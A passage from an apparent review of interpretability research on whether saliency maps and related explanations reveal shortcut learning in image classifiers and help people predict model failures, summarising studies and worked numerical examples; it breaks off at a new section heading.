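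The researchers drew maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a category's score among the pixels. On horse pictures, the network's maps were brightest on the horse and rider. Some of the other classifier's maps were brightest in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made that classifier much less likely to answer "horse" but hardly affected the network. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

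Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse relied on its questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when their faces were hidden.

The map exposed the shortcut because the tag was visible, small and well away from the horse, so anyone who saw a bright spot there would know that something was wrong. But the same study found another shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 categories. The network needed square pictures, so the software padded their edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network learned to treat this padding as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers found this only when a program grouped the maps by similarity and showed that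 the network had several distinct ways of recognising aeroplanes.

### Where the shortcut lies

How much a map can reveal depends largely on where the shortcut is:

| Shortcut | Example | Map of a model that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the object | A tag in the corner | Bright away from the object, unlike a human map |
| On the object | Colour, texture, or a medical device over the diseased area | Bright on the object, like a human map |
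| Spread over the whole picture | Blur, or the traces of a particular scanner | Evenly faint, or bright wherever the trace is easiest to detect |
| A property of the object | Its size or position | Bright on the object or its outline, like a human map |

Only the first kind reliably makes a map look wrong. Reliance on backgrounds belongs here, and a human-like map is real evidence against it.

A shortcut on the object can leave the map looking perfect. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a network trained to find collapsed lungs might learn to find drains instead. Its map would be bright on the affected side of the chest, where a radiologist would look, but the network would miss untreated patients. The two-pixel models with identical maps had the same problem, and so do networks that rely on non-robust features on the object.

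If a shortcut covers the whole picture, as a scanner's faint noise does, the map may even be brightest on the object, because the noise is easier to detect against some surfaces than others.

Shortcuts based on size and position are even harder to detect, because a model has to use the object itself to measure them. Suppose a wildlife camera stands beside a heron's nest, so herons look large in its pictures and other birds look small. A classifier that labelled every large bird "heron" would have an explanation map that traces the bird. It would also mislabel a swan close to the camera, and the warden could not foresee this from the map.

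The choice of picture also matters, because about four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag for a map to highlight.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

Some maps have a more basic fault, which is that they depend too little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested popular methods of drawing maps for this fault. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, though it could still only guess on new pictures. A faithful map should change a great deal in both tests.

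The plain saliency gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarser map from the network's last layer of image filters. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network. People expect a map to be bright along the outline of a bird, so these maps looked plausible even though they were not faithful to the network.

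When the researchers randomised the network's weights, the pattern of positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients maps soon lost any relation to the original. But with the signs removed, the maps still showed a recognisable bird, so someone judging by eye could have accepted a map from a network that had lost much of what it had learned.

These results are old, but researchers still use the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights test to a new transformer designed to be easier to interpret, and reports that its maps change substantially, as they should. The harmonizer uses the plain gradient, so it avoids the fault found in Guided Backprop. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and such a map can still miss a shortcut.

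### Planting shortcuts to see whether anyone finds them

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building networks with shortcuts they had chosen. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified ten dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three shortcuts in a single category of training pictures: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

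They then added the shortcut to pictures that a network had placed in other categories. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 per cent of its answers switched to the planted category. For comparison, they used normal networks whose answers switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every shortcut.

They tested four kinds of map: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of a picture. They scored the visual similarity of maps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For the hand X-rays, the average scores were:

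| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant network on tagged pictures, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Blur-reliant network on blurred pictures, and an ideal map showing only the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
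| Tag-reliant network and normal network, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps revealed the tag fairly well to a tester who knew to look at tagged pictures, but they revealed the blur poorly even when the tester knew about it. The normal network's maps were also moderately bright on the tag, although that network did not rely on it, so a bright tag is only a reason to investigate.

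The last row represents a tester who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this tester to the problem. The scores are less clear-cut. By the study's own scale, three of the four methods drew noticeably different maps for the two networks. But a tester usually has no normal network to compare with. Even with one, the tester would have to work out that the difference came from a tag that appeared in none of the pictures.

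The study also tested two kinds of explanation that don't use maps. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a category depends on a concept that the tester supplies. To test for hospital tags, the tester collects pictures with tags, and the software finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other pictures. It then calculates whether moving in that direction would raise the category's score. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only for medically relevant parts of the hand, such as the wrist, the results for the shortcut networks were similar to those for the normal ones.

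The second kind ranks the training pictures by their influence on the network's answer to a given picture. More of the top-ranked pictures contained the shortcut if the tester chose a picture that also contained it, so here too the tester had to choose the right picture. Worse, the top-ranked pictures belonged to the correct category more often when the network relied on a shortcut, which could reassure a tester who took matching categories as a sign of quality.

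Finally, 200 people judged whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received explanations and others saw only the classifier's answers, and the researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median ratings were:

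| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat warier, but the typical participant rejected the flawed classifier only after both a warning and TCAV results that covered the shortcut. People who saw influential training pictures also gave the normal classifier a 3, so their lower rating didn't come from telling the two apart.

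Nobody had trained these networks to have human-like maps. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier evidence that gradients are a better guide to the features a network uses if it is adversarially trained. Harmonized or adversarially trained networks might therefore do better on the tag. They seem less likely to help with the blur, because it has no shape for a person to paint.

### Changing the map without changing the answer

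So far, the maps have failed by accident, but somebody can also make them fail on purpose. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered pictures so that a network gave the same answers but its maps showed whatever the researchers wanted. For a picture x, they searched for a slightly different picture x′ with a low value of

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

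where h is the map, t is the map they wanted, g is the list of the network's outputs, and γ sets the importance of keeping those outputs the same. In one demonstration, the new map was a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

The attack worked on all six methods tested, including the plain gradient, with 100 pictures for each. The changes to the pictures were hard to see, the network's answer never changed, and its outputs typically shifted by about 0.001.

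This is possible because a network's score can be nearly smooth overall while its slope changes sharply over very small changes in the input. For example, if the score for a single pixel value x is x + 0.001 sin(1000x), the gradient is 2 at x = 0 but 0 at x = 0.00314, although the score has risen by only 0.00314. On a gradient map, the pixel would go from bright to dark.

Dombrowski and colleagues show that smoothing out these bends when drawing the map largely restores the original map. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but this is considerably harder. For a wildlife camera, where nobody is tampering with the pictures, the attack matters mainly because it shows that a gradient describes the model's behaviour only for images very close to the one being explained.

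Changing the network threatens the argument from maps more than changing the picture does. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues that training can give a network almost any explanation without changing how it behaves on real data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, a and b, have the same value in every photograph. The scores a, b and 5b − 4a then agree on every photograph, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 5). Adding a training penalty for maps that are dark at b could therefore brighten the map there without changing the network's answer on any photograph.

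The harmonizer is a training penalty on the gradient, so in principle a network could satisfy it partly by making its map look human while keeping a shortcut. The harmonized ViT's accuracy curve is nearly human, which suggests that its training changed more than the map, but the curve averages over many pictures and can't rule out a shortcut in a particular category.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The bill and the water in the earlier heron example are such features, since equally accurate classifiers could rely mainly on either.

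### What the impossibility theorem requires

The theorem proved by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It applies to questions like "would the score change if this part of the picture were slightly different?" and has three main conditions:

- The comparison images that the method uses must include some that lie outside the small range of changes in question. An all-black picture usually does.
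- The set of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave in either of the ways in question near the picture and bend freely further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.
- The tester must rely on the map alone, without further knowledge of the data or of how the model learned.

Suppose a tester uses some rule to decide from the map whether a model depends on a watermark. The rule has some chance of recognising a model that does, and some chance of clearing a model that doesn't. Under these conditions, the two chances add up to at most 1 in the worst case. The tester could reach the same total without the map by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always answering "yes" (1 + 0).

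The worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained in the usual way. On three datasets of small images, they used the maps to predict which pixels would affect the output most if changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, and so did the plain gradient, which the theorem doesn't cover. However, these predictions were about single pixels. A hospital tag covers many pixels, and the maps in the planted-shortcut study did show it to people who knew where to look. The results give more reason to distrust fine detail in a map than to ignore a large bright patch in the wrong place.

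They recommend instead running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which comes with a guarantee but can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, the tester wants to know whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels where a watermark appears. Detecting this more than 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A computer can handle 20,000 runs, but the tester still has to suggest which ten pixels to test.

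### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Defenders of explanations can reply that researchers should improve the methods instead of abandoning them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to Adebayo and colleagues by arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common way to score different kinds of explanation on this task. Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery of the aeroplane padding supports this view, because they found the shortcut by comparing large numbers of maps that people had already looked through. But comparing maps can reveal a shortcut only if it leaves some distinctive mark on them.

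Concept-based explanations are meant to show what a model detects as well as where. TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks to supply, so later methods extract concepts automatically. One of them, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation on their planted shortcuts, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the pictures and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

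CRAFT, the method in *Sparks of Explainability*, extracts concepts from the network's own activity and might reveal more shortcuts than maps do. For example, it could separate a chest drain from the lung beneath it, which a map cannot do. But Fel shows that concept methods implicitly use attribution methods, the techniques that produce maps, to estimate how much each concept matters. Concept methods may therefore share some of the maps' weaknesses.

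Researchers can also test for a shortcut without using an explanation, by changing the picture and seeing how the classifier's output changes. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari showed how the classifier responded to the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of test to establish which of their networks relied on a shortcut. These tests work for every kind of shortcut in the table, including blur and size, but somebody has to think of the right change, and a map can help by suggesting one.

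Larger models still need such tests. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns in questions about realistic pictures and tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Even the most advanced of them often relied on these patterns. Newer models may do better, but training on vast collections of images and text did not remove the problem in the models tested.

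In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) try to find shortcuts without first suspecting a particular one. Their method examines models that rank pictures by how well they match a piece of text. One program writes a caption for every picture in a collection, and another lists the things the captions mention. The method then checks whether any of these things are more common among the model's top-ranked pictures than in the whole collection.

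For example, when a model called AIMv2 ranked photographs of faces by how well they matched the word "person", pictures captioned as showing an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common near the top than overall, and smiling faces were 12.3 points more common. The researchers repeated the test on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations found across several models pointed in the same direction. This is good evidence that the associations came from the models and not from one set of photographs.

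The captions don't have to be perfect. If the captioner mentions a thing in a share α of the pictures that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

Suppose water appears in 40 per cent of all the pictures and 70 per cent of the top-ranked ones. A captioner with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1 would report water in 38 and 59 per cent, which shrinks the difference from 30 points to 21 but preserves its direction. The formula assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in both groups. That assumption could fail if the captioner detects water more readily in typical pictures of herons, which the model ranks highest.

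The same formula shows that the method will miss any feature the captioner cannot perceive. For such a feature, α equals β, so the observed difference is zero however strongly the model relies on it. An association in the rankings also doesn't establish what the model responds to, since smiling faces may differ from others in lighting or pose. Changing the smile, lighting or pose one at a time would help identify which of them affects the model's response.

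Ordinary training data contains shortcuts that neither people nor captioners can see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and file compression leave in a picture. Photographers tend to shoot football with longer lenses than they use for plots of land, so the lens can be a clue to the subject. To test whether networks exploit such clues, they compressed ImageNet's training pictures in 22 ways and linked each category to one of them, varying how reliable the link was. The more reliable the link, the more a picture's compression influenced the trained network's answer.

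When the link was strong, the networks did worse on the ordinary test pictures. But they did better on test pictures compressed the same way as the training pictures, so a test drawn from the same source would have made the shortcut look like an improvement. The researchers also trained networks on captioned pictures, using the same method as CLIP. The networks trained on collections with a stronger link between camera settings and subject were more easily misled by differences between cameras.

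The links in the original ImageNet are much weaker than the strongest ones in the experiment, so the effect on an ordinary network should be smaller. The effect is also easier to reduce than to find, because a developer can reduce it without knowing which traces the network would have used. Randomly changing the colours of training pictures, blurring them and turning some grey made networks much less sensitive to traces left by compression and by cameras. These changes won't help if the shortcut is the size of the heron.

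## Whether people can predict a model's failures

Researchers can test the argument's conclusion directly by asking people to predict a model's failures. In a failure prediction task, participants see an input, such as a photograph, and say whether the model will get it right before they see its answer.

Raw accuracy is a misleading score for this task. Suppose the warden's classifier gets 90 of 100 pictures right. The warden predicts eight failures, and four of them happen. Foreseeing four of the ten failures could be very useful, yet the warden has made 90 correct predictions (4 failures and 86 successes), the same number as someone who always predicted success. Balanced accuracy is a fairer score. It averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a person predicts correctly. Always predicting success scores 50 per cent, and the warden scores (86/90 + 4/10)/2, or about 68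 per cent.

### Forecasts without practice

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of this kind, using a visual question answering program that got about 62 per cent of questions right on a standard test, a competitive score at the time. The researchers told 88 people only that the program was an AI trained to answer questions about images, then asked them to predict its success on 1,000 pairs of questions and pictures.

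The participants' predictions were correct 59.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always guessed that the program would succeed (61.5 per cent). Their balanced accuracy was 54.2 per cent, so they could tell successes from failures somewhat better than chance. But they were too optimistic, expecting the program to succeed 75.5 per cent of the time. These figures imply that they foresaw about 30 per cent of its failures and wrongly expected failure on about 21 per cent of its successes. The program failed on about 47 per cent of the questions where they predicted failure, compared with 38 per cent of all questions. A supervisor who checked only the answers that these people distrusted would have missed most of the mistakes.

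They often expected the program to count well, though such programs counted badly. Counting a few umbrellas is easy for a person, so they may have judged the program by what they find easy themselves.

People were also too optimistic about an image classifier. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results. The network was right on only six of the 14 (42.9 per cent), but participants expected it to be right 67.3 per cent of the time. They foresaw about 42 per cent of its failures and wrongly expected failure on about 21 per cent of its successes. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support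 firm conclusions about how well people predict each type of outcome.

### What people learn from feedback

People improved a great deal when they could see the program fail. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) also reports an experiment in which each participant saw one question, such as "What room is this?", paired with 100 pictures. Participants practiced on the first 50 pictures, and some of them learned after each guess whether the program had been right. The last 50 were the test, and nobody received feedback on them.

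Someone who always guessed "right" would have scored 58.3 per cent on this test. People who had practised without feedback scored 62.7 per cent, and those who had received feedback scored 13.1 percentage points more, or about 76 per cent.

Other participants had to predict the program's exact answer from its 1,000 possible ones, which is close to the most demanding grade of foresight. They succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time without feedback and 51.1 per cent with it. The second figure is well above the 31.4 per cent they could have scored by always giving the program's most common answer to that question.

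People learned how the program differed from a person. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed. When asked about the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole scene. People learned to predict such answers after seeing 50 examples, which supports the view that foreseeing failures depends on a simple and stable pattern of errors rather than on human-like vision.

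It is less clear how far this learning would carry over. Each participant practised on the question used in the test, so the experiment doesn't show that practice with "Is it raining?" would help with "How many people are there?" Patterns that are easy to see can also be hard to apply. When the researchers grouped practice pictures that had received the same answer, people guessed the program's answer more often during practice (68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 49.3 without grouping) but less often on the single pictures in the test (41.6 per cent, compared with 51.1). However, in informal trials, people who had learned to predict one program could also predict another.

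The program dates from 2016, and newer models make fewer and different mistakes, so a person might have to watch one for much longer to learn how it tends to fail.

### Where maps helped and where they did not

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave some participants one of three explanations: a bar chart of the program's confidence in its top five answers, a map of its attention to the picture and the words of the question, or a Grad-CAM map. None significantly improved people's predictions, with or without feedback. In the 2017 version of the study, only 14 people tried each explanation on each task, so it could have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

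The maps did contain some useful information. A small neural network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the program's failures with 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent when a description of the picture's visual features replaced the map. But the network had learned from tens of thousands of examples, far more than a person could study.

In the cat and horse experiment, half of the participants saw maps alongside the example photographs. They predicted the network's results correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for the others. This was a small gain, given that someone who always predicted an error would have scored 57.1 per cent. The maps also changed what people noticed. Participants who saw them wrote more about parts of the animal, such as ears and legs, and less about lighting, colour and background, although these may also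 affect the network.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study, with 1,150 participants, of when maps help. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures. Some also saw a map with each of the first five. Nobody saw maps while predicting, so a map could help only by teaching a rule that applied to new pictures. A control group saw maps of what catches the eye in each picture, which had nothing to do with the classifier.

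There were three tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the classifier told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. For the huskies and foxes, the classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so a person who knew the animals and always expected the right answer would score 50 per cent. Averaged over the three tests, participants predicted this share of its answers correctly:

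| Map shown during practice | Huskies and wolves (%) | Leaves (%) | Foxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Maps helped a lot with the huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM did best, and somewhat with the leaves. With the foxes, none of the six methods tested made a significant difference. Methods that scored better on a standard measure of faithfulness were not more useful to people.

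Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where a classifier finds its evidence but not what it detects there, an explanation Fel later repeated in his thesis. They found support for this in that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both categories. But with only three pairs of categories, something else about the foxes could explain the result.

The result casts some doubt on the idea that a human-looking map makes a model predictable. The maps helped when they showed people something they would not have guessed, such as a classifier's reliance on snow. A harmonized model's map of a fox might teach people very little if it were bright on the face, where most of them would look anyway. People might still predict such a model well without a map, by relying on their own eyesight, but this study did not test that. Thomas Fel and Thomas Serre co-wrote both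 this study and the 2022 study that introduced the harmonizer, so they had a good test of predictability and human-like models at about the same time. Neither study reports applying the test to those models.

A map might also help people judge an answer the model has already given. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* by showing people a photograph of a bird with four Grad-CAM maps, each explaining why the bird might belong to a different species. They hid the species' names and asked which map went with the correct species. Fifty people took part in each version of the experiment.

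The maps were less helpful when the classifier was wrong, which is when a supervisor would most need them. Participants chose the correct map 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier's answer was correct, but only 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 51.2 and 30.0 per cent.

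Kim and colleagues also asked participants which answer the classifier had chosen. Participants picked its answer 53.6 per cent of the time for birds it had misidentified. They may have found the map for the classifier's answer the most convincing, whether or not that answer was correct.

*HIVE* also tested classifiers that justify an answer by matching parts of a picture to stored examples, called prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test hides some of the information these classifiers use and asks people for ratings too fine-grained to be reliable. This is a reason to discount *HIVE*'s prototype results, but it has little bearing on its Grad-CAM results.

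### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a human-like model with an ordinary one. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that made this comparison or asked people to predict the errors of a vision or vision-language model. Such studies may exist elsewhere.

Some recent work suggests that newer models fail in regular ways. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by models that process both pictures and text into 11 causes, such as missing a decisive visual cue. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failing models failed for the same reason. Models that failed questions about whether something could reach or fit somewhere, for example, mostly did so because they misjudged size. A person could learn to be wary of such questions, which is the weakest grade of foresight. But the causes are broad, and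 knowing a shared cause isn't enough to predict which questions about size a model will get wrong.

The closest evidence on human-like maps comes from the 2026 clicking study by Colin and colleagues. Models whose maps overlapped more with human attention maps did not have noticeably more predictable features (correlation 0.14), but models whose features responded to small, well-defined regions did (0.91). The study tested only six models, none of them harmonized, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit from human-like maps, but it gives little support for relying on them.

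The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could train one network design twice with the same recipe, once with the harmonizer and once without. They would then choose a set of photographs on which both versions had the same accuracy, and ask people to predict whether each version would be right. Only some participants would see maps.

Before anyone has seen a map or received feedback, people have no reason to make different predictions for the two versions. One group's predictions could therefore serve for both. For example, suppose each version fails on 20 of 100 photographs, and 12 of these failures are shared. That leaves eight photographs on which only the harmonized version fails and eight on which only the ordinary one does. Participants expect failure on 25 photographs:

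| Photographs | Number | Number on which participants expect failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions fail | 12 | 6 |
| Only the harmonized version fails | 8 | 5 |
| Only the ordinary version fails | 8 | 1 |
| Neither version fails | 72 | 13 |

In this example, people foresee 11 of the harmonized version's failures and seven of the ordinary version's. Their predictions are correct 77 times for the harmonized version and 69 times for the ordinary one, while always guessing "right" would be correct 80 times for either. But the harmonized version's failures would be easier to foresee, and the whole difference would come from the 16 photographs on which only one version fails. The researchers would need enough of these to measure the difference reliably, so they would probably have to start with thousands of photographs.

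The next step would be to give separate groups feedback on one version or the other, and to show maps to only some of the groups. If people predicted the harmonized version better from the start, that would be the first direct support for the argument. If they did so only after practice, its errors would be easier to learn but not foreseeable without that practice. If only the groups with maps did better, the benefit would depend on showing people the maps.

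One control that would make the results easier to interpret is a third version of the network, trained with human attention maps shuffled between photographs. It would help show whether any benefit comes from what people marked. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a preprint on AligNet, shows how useful a matched control can be. The researchers found the pairs of images on which an aligned network and its control, UnaligNet, disagreed most about similarity, then asked 49 people to rate those pairs. The people's ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the aligned network's judgements and −0.12 with the control's, which was too weak to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence that the training worked, but the study didn't test whether people could predict either network's mistakes.

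The other control tests how well people do without useful information about the model. Before their main study, Colin and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which people chose which of two pictures would activate part of a network, but replaced the helpful examples with nearly uninformative ones. Participants still did better than guessing, scoring 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a ViT, probably by ruling out the wrong picture. The ResNet had scored higher in the original experiment, but the ViT did better relative to these baselines. A similar difference in baselines could make a harmonized network seem more predictable than it is.

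### Networks that predict other networks' errors

A supervisor could also let a machine do the predicting. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained networks they call mentors to predict when another network, the mentee, would misclassify a picture. The mentor sees the same picture as the mentee and answers "correct" or "wrong". Its training reduces this loss:

L = α · L_r + (1 − α) · L_d, where α = (n/N)^q

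L_r penalises wrong predictions about whether the mentee is correct, and L_d penalises differences between the probabilities that the mentor and the mentee assign to each category. n is the current pass through the training data, N is the total number of passes, and q sets how quickly the emphasis changes. The mentor therefore mainly imitates the mentee at first and gradually concentrates on predicting its errors. Leaving out the imitation reduced balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.9 to 59.3 per cent, so learning what the mentee would answer helped the mentor.

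Mentors learned most from pictures that an attacker had altered very slightly. Han and Zhang suggest that such pictures lie close to the boundaries between the mentee's categories and so reveal where those boundaries are. Their best mentor, a vision transformer trained on pictures of this kind, predicted a ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 70.4 per cent, averaged over ordinary, distorted and attacked pictures. The best earlier method scored 66.7 per cent, and predicting an error whenever the ResNet-50's confidence fell below 70 per cent scored 65.1 per cent.

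Mentors trained on one mentee did almost as well on a mentee with a different design. This fits the finding that different networks tend to fail on the same pictures, and it suggests that much of what a mentor learns is which pictures are hard for networks in general. Training on heavily altered pictures worked badly. Raising the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 8/255 lowered a mentor's balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.3 to 49.7 per cent, no better than guessing.

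The best mentor's 70.4 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 54.2 per cent that untrained people scored on visual questions, because the models, pictures and tasks were all different. Han and Zhang don't report testing people on the mentor's task. In the earlier experiments on visual questions, people with feedback scored about 76 per cent, better than some of the automatic predictors. The best automatic predictor, which used the program's full list of 1,000 probabilities, reached 81 per cent. Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether people or machines are better, because people and machines were trained so differently.

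If a mentor can predict errors that people can't, those errors follow a pattern in the pictures, even if nobody can see or describe it. A warning about a particular heron is useful to the warden even if nobody understands the reason for it, and it doesn't require the classifier to resemble a person. But at this level of accuracy, many of the warnings would be false. Suppose a classifier fails on 10 of 100 pictures, and a mentor is 70 per cent accurate on both failures and successes. It will flag seven of the failures and 27 of the successes, so the warden will have to check 34 pictures and will still miss three failures.

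A mentor also can't flag a picture until the camera has taken it. Somebody deciding where to put the camera needs to know beforehand that the classifier will do badly in dry fields. Researchers could learn some of this by examining which pictures the mentor flags and looking for a rule that people can use. Otherwise, the warden has to trust the mentor, which is itself a network trained on certain kinds of failure, and will need some way of knowing when it is wrong.

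## Whether human-looking explanations lead people to rely on a model too much

In practice, the warden will often see the classifier's answer, perhaps with a map of what it relied on, before deciding whether to accept the answer. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer when one could have done better alone. A human-looking map might prevent this by showing the warden what the classifier used. But it might also encourage overreliance, because a bright patch on the bill looks like a good reason to believe the answer "heron", even if the bird is an egret.

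### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that researchers often confuse how faithful an explanation is to the model with how plausible it looks to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a program trained to imitate human explanations may sound convincing, but nothing guarantees that its text describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance if a judge trusts it when deciding whether a defendant is likely to reoffend.

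Their opinion piece is about programs that process text, but its advice also applies to image maps. They argue that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation looks or by comparing it with what people think the model should have used. By that standard, a high score for agreement with ClickMe maps is evidence of plausibility. A harmonized model's map may also be faithful, since the training changes the model itself, but the score can't show that it is.

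Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical case in which an unfaithful explanation is useful. A program highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the program decided, but they would help people make better decisions because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer. So a map can help people reject wrong answers if it tends to look worse when the model is wrong. Training every map to look sensible could remove that difference.

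### What a map on the bird is worth

Suppose a classifier names 80 of 100 birds correctly. Its map falls on the bird in 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Its developers then retrain it so that the map falls on the bird 95 per cent of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong, and its accuracy stays the same.

| Classifier and map | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right (%) |
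|---|---|---|---|
| Original, map on the bird | 64 | 8 | 89 |
| Original, map elsewhere | 16 | 12 | 57 |
| Retrained, map on the bird | 76 | 19 | 80 |
| Retrained, map elsewhere | 4 | 1 | 80 |

If r is the classifier's accuracy, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong answers whose maps fall on the bird, then

chance of a right answer, given a map on the bird = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

When a and b are equal, they cancel out and leave r, so the position of the map tells the warden nothing.

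With the original classifier, a warden who checks only the 28 pictures whose maps fall off the bird will find 12 of the 20 errors. After the retraining, the same warden will check five pictures and find one error, missing the other 19 because their maps fall on the bird and look reassuring. Better accuracy would only partly solve the problem. If the retraining also halved the errors to ten, nine or ten of them would still have a map on the bird, compared with eight before.

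But retraining could also make the map more informative. If it raised the share to 95 per cent for right answers and left it at 40 per cent for wrong ones, an answer whose map fell elsewhere would be right only 25 per cent of the time, which is a much clearer warning than before.

An average alignment score can't show which of these happens in harmonized models, because it combines right and wrong answers. Researchers would need to test a model on new photographs, draw the map for the answer it gave, and compare how closely the maps match human ones when the model is right and when it is wrong. They should do this for a harmonized network and an ordinary one of equal accuracy.

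Researchers would then need to show people the model's answers with and without maps and record how often they accepted correct and incorrect answers. Another group could see a decoy, a bright patch that software places on the object regardless of what the model relied on. If the decoy raised acceptance as much as the real map did, people would be responding to how the map looked rather than to what it showed about the model. None of the experiments below is reported to have tested a harmonized model, so they show only how people respond to AI advice and explanations more generally.

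### Accepting answers whether right or wrong

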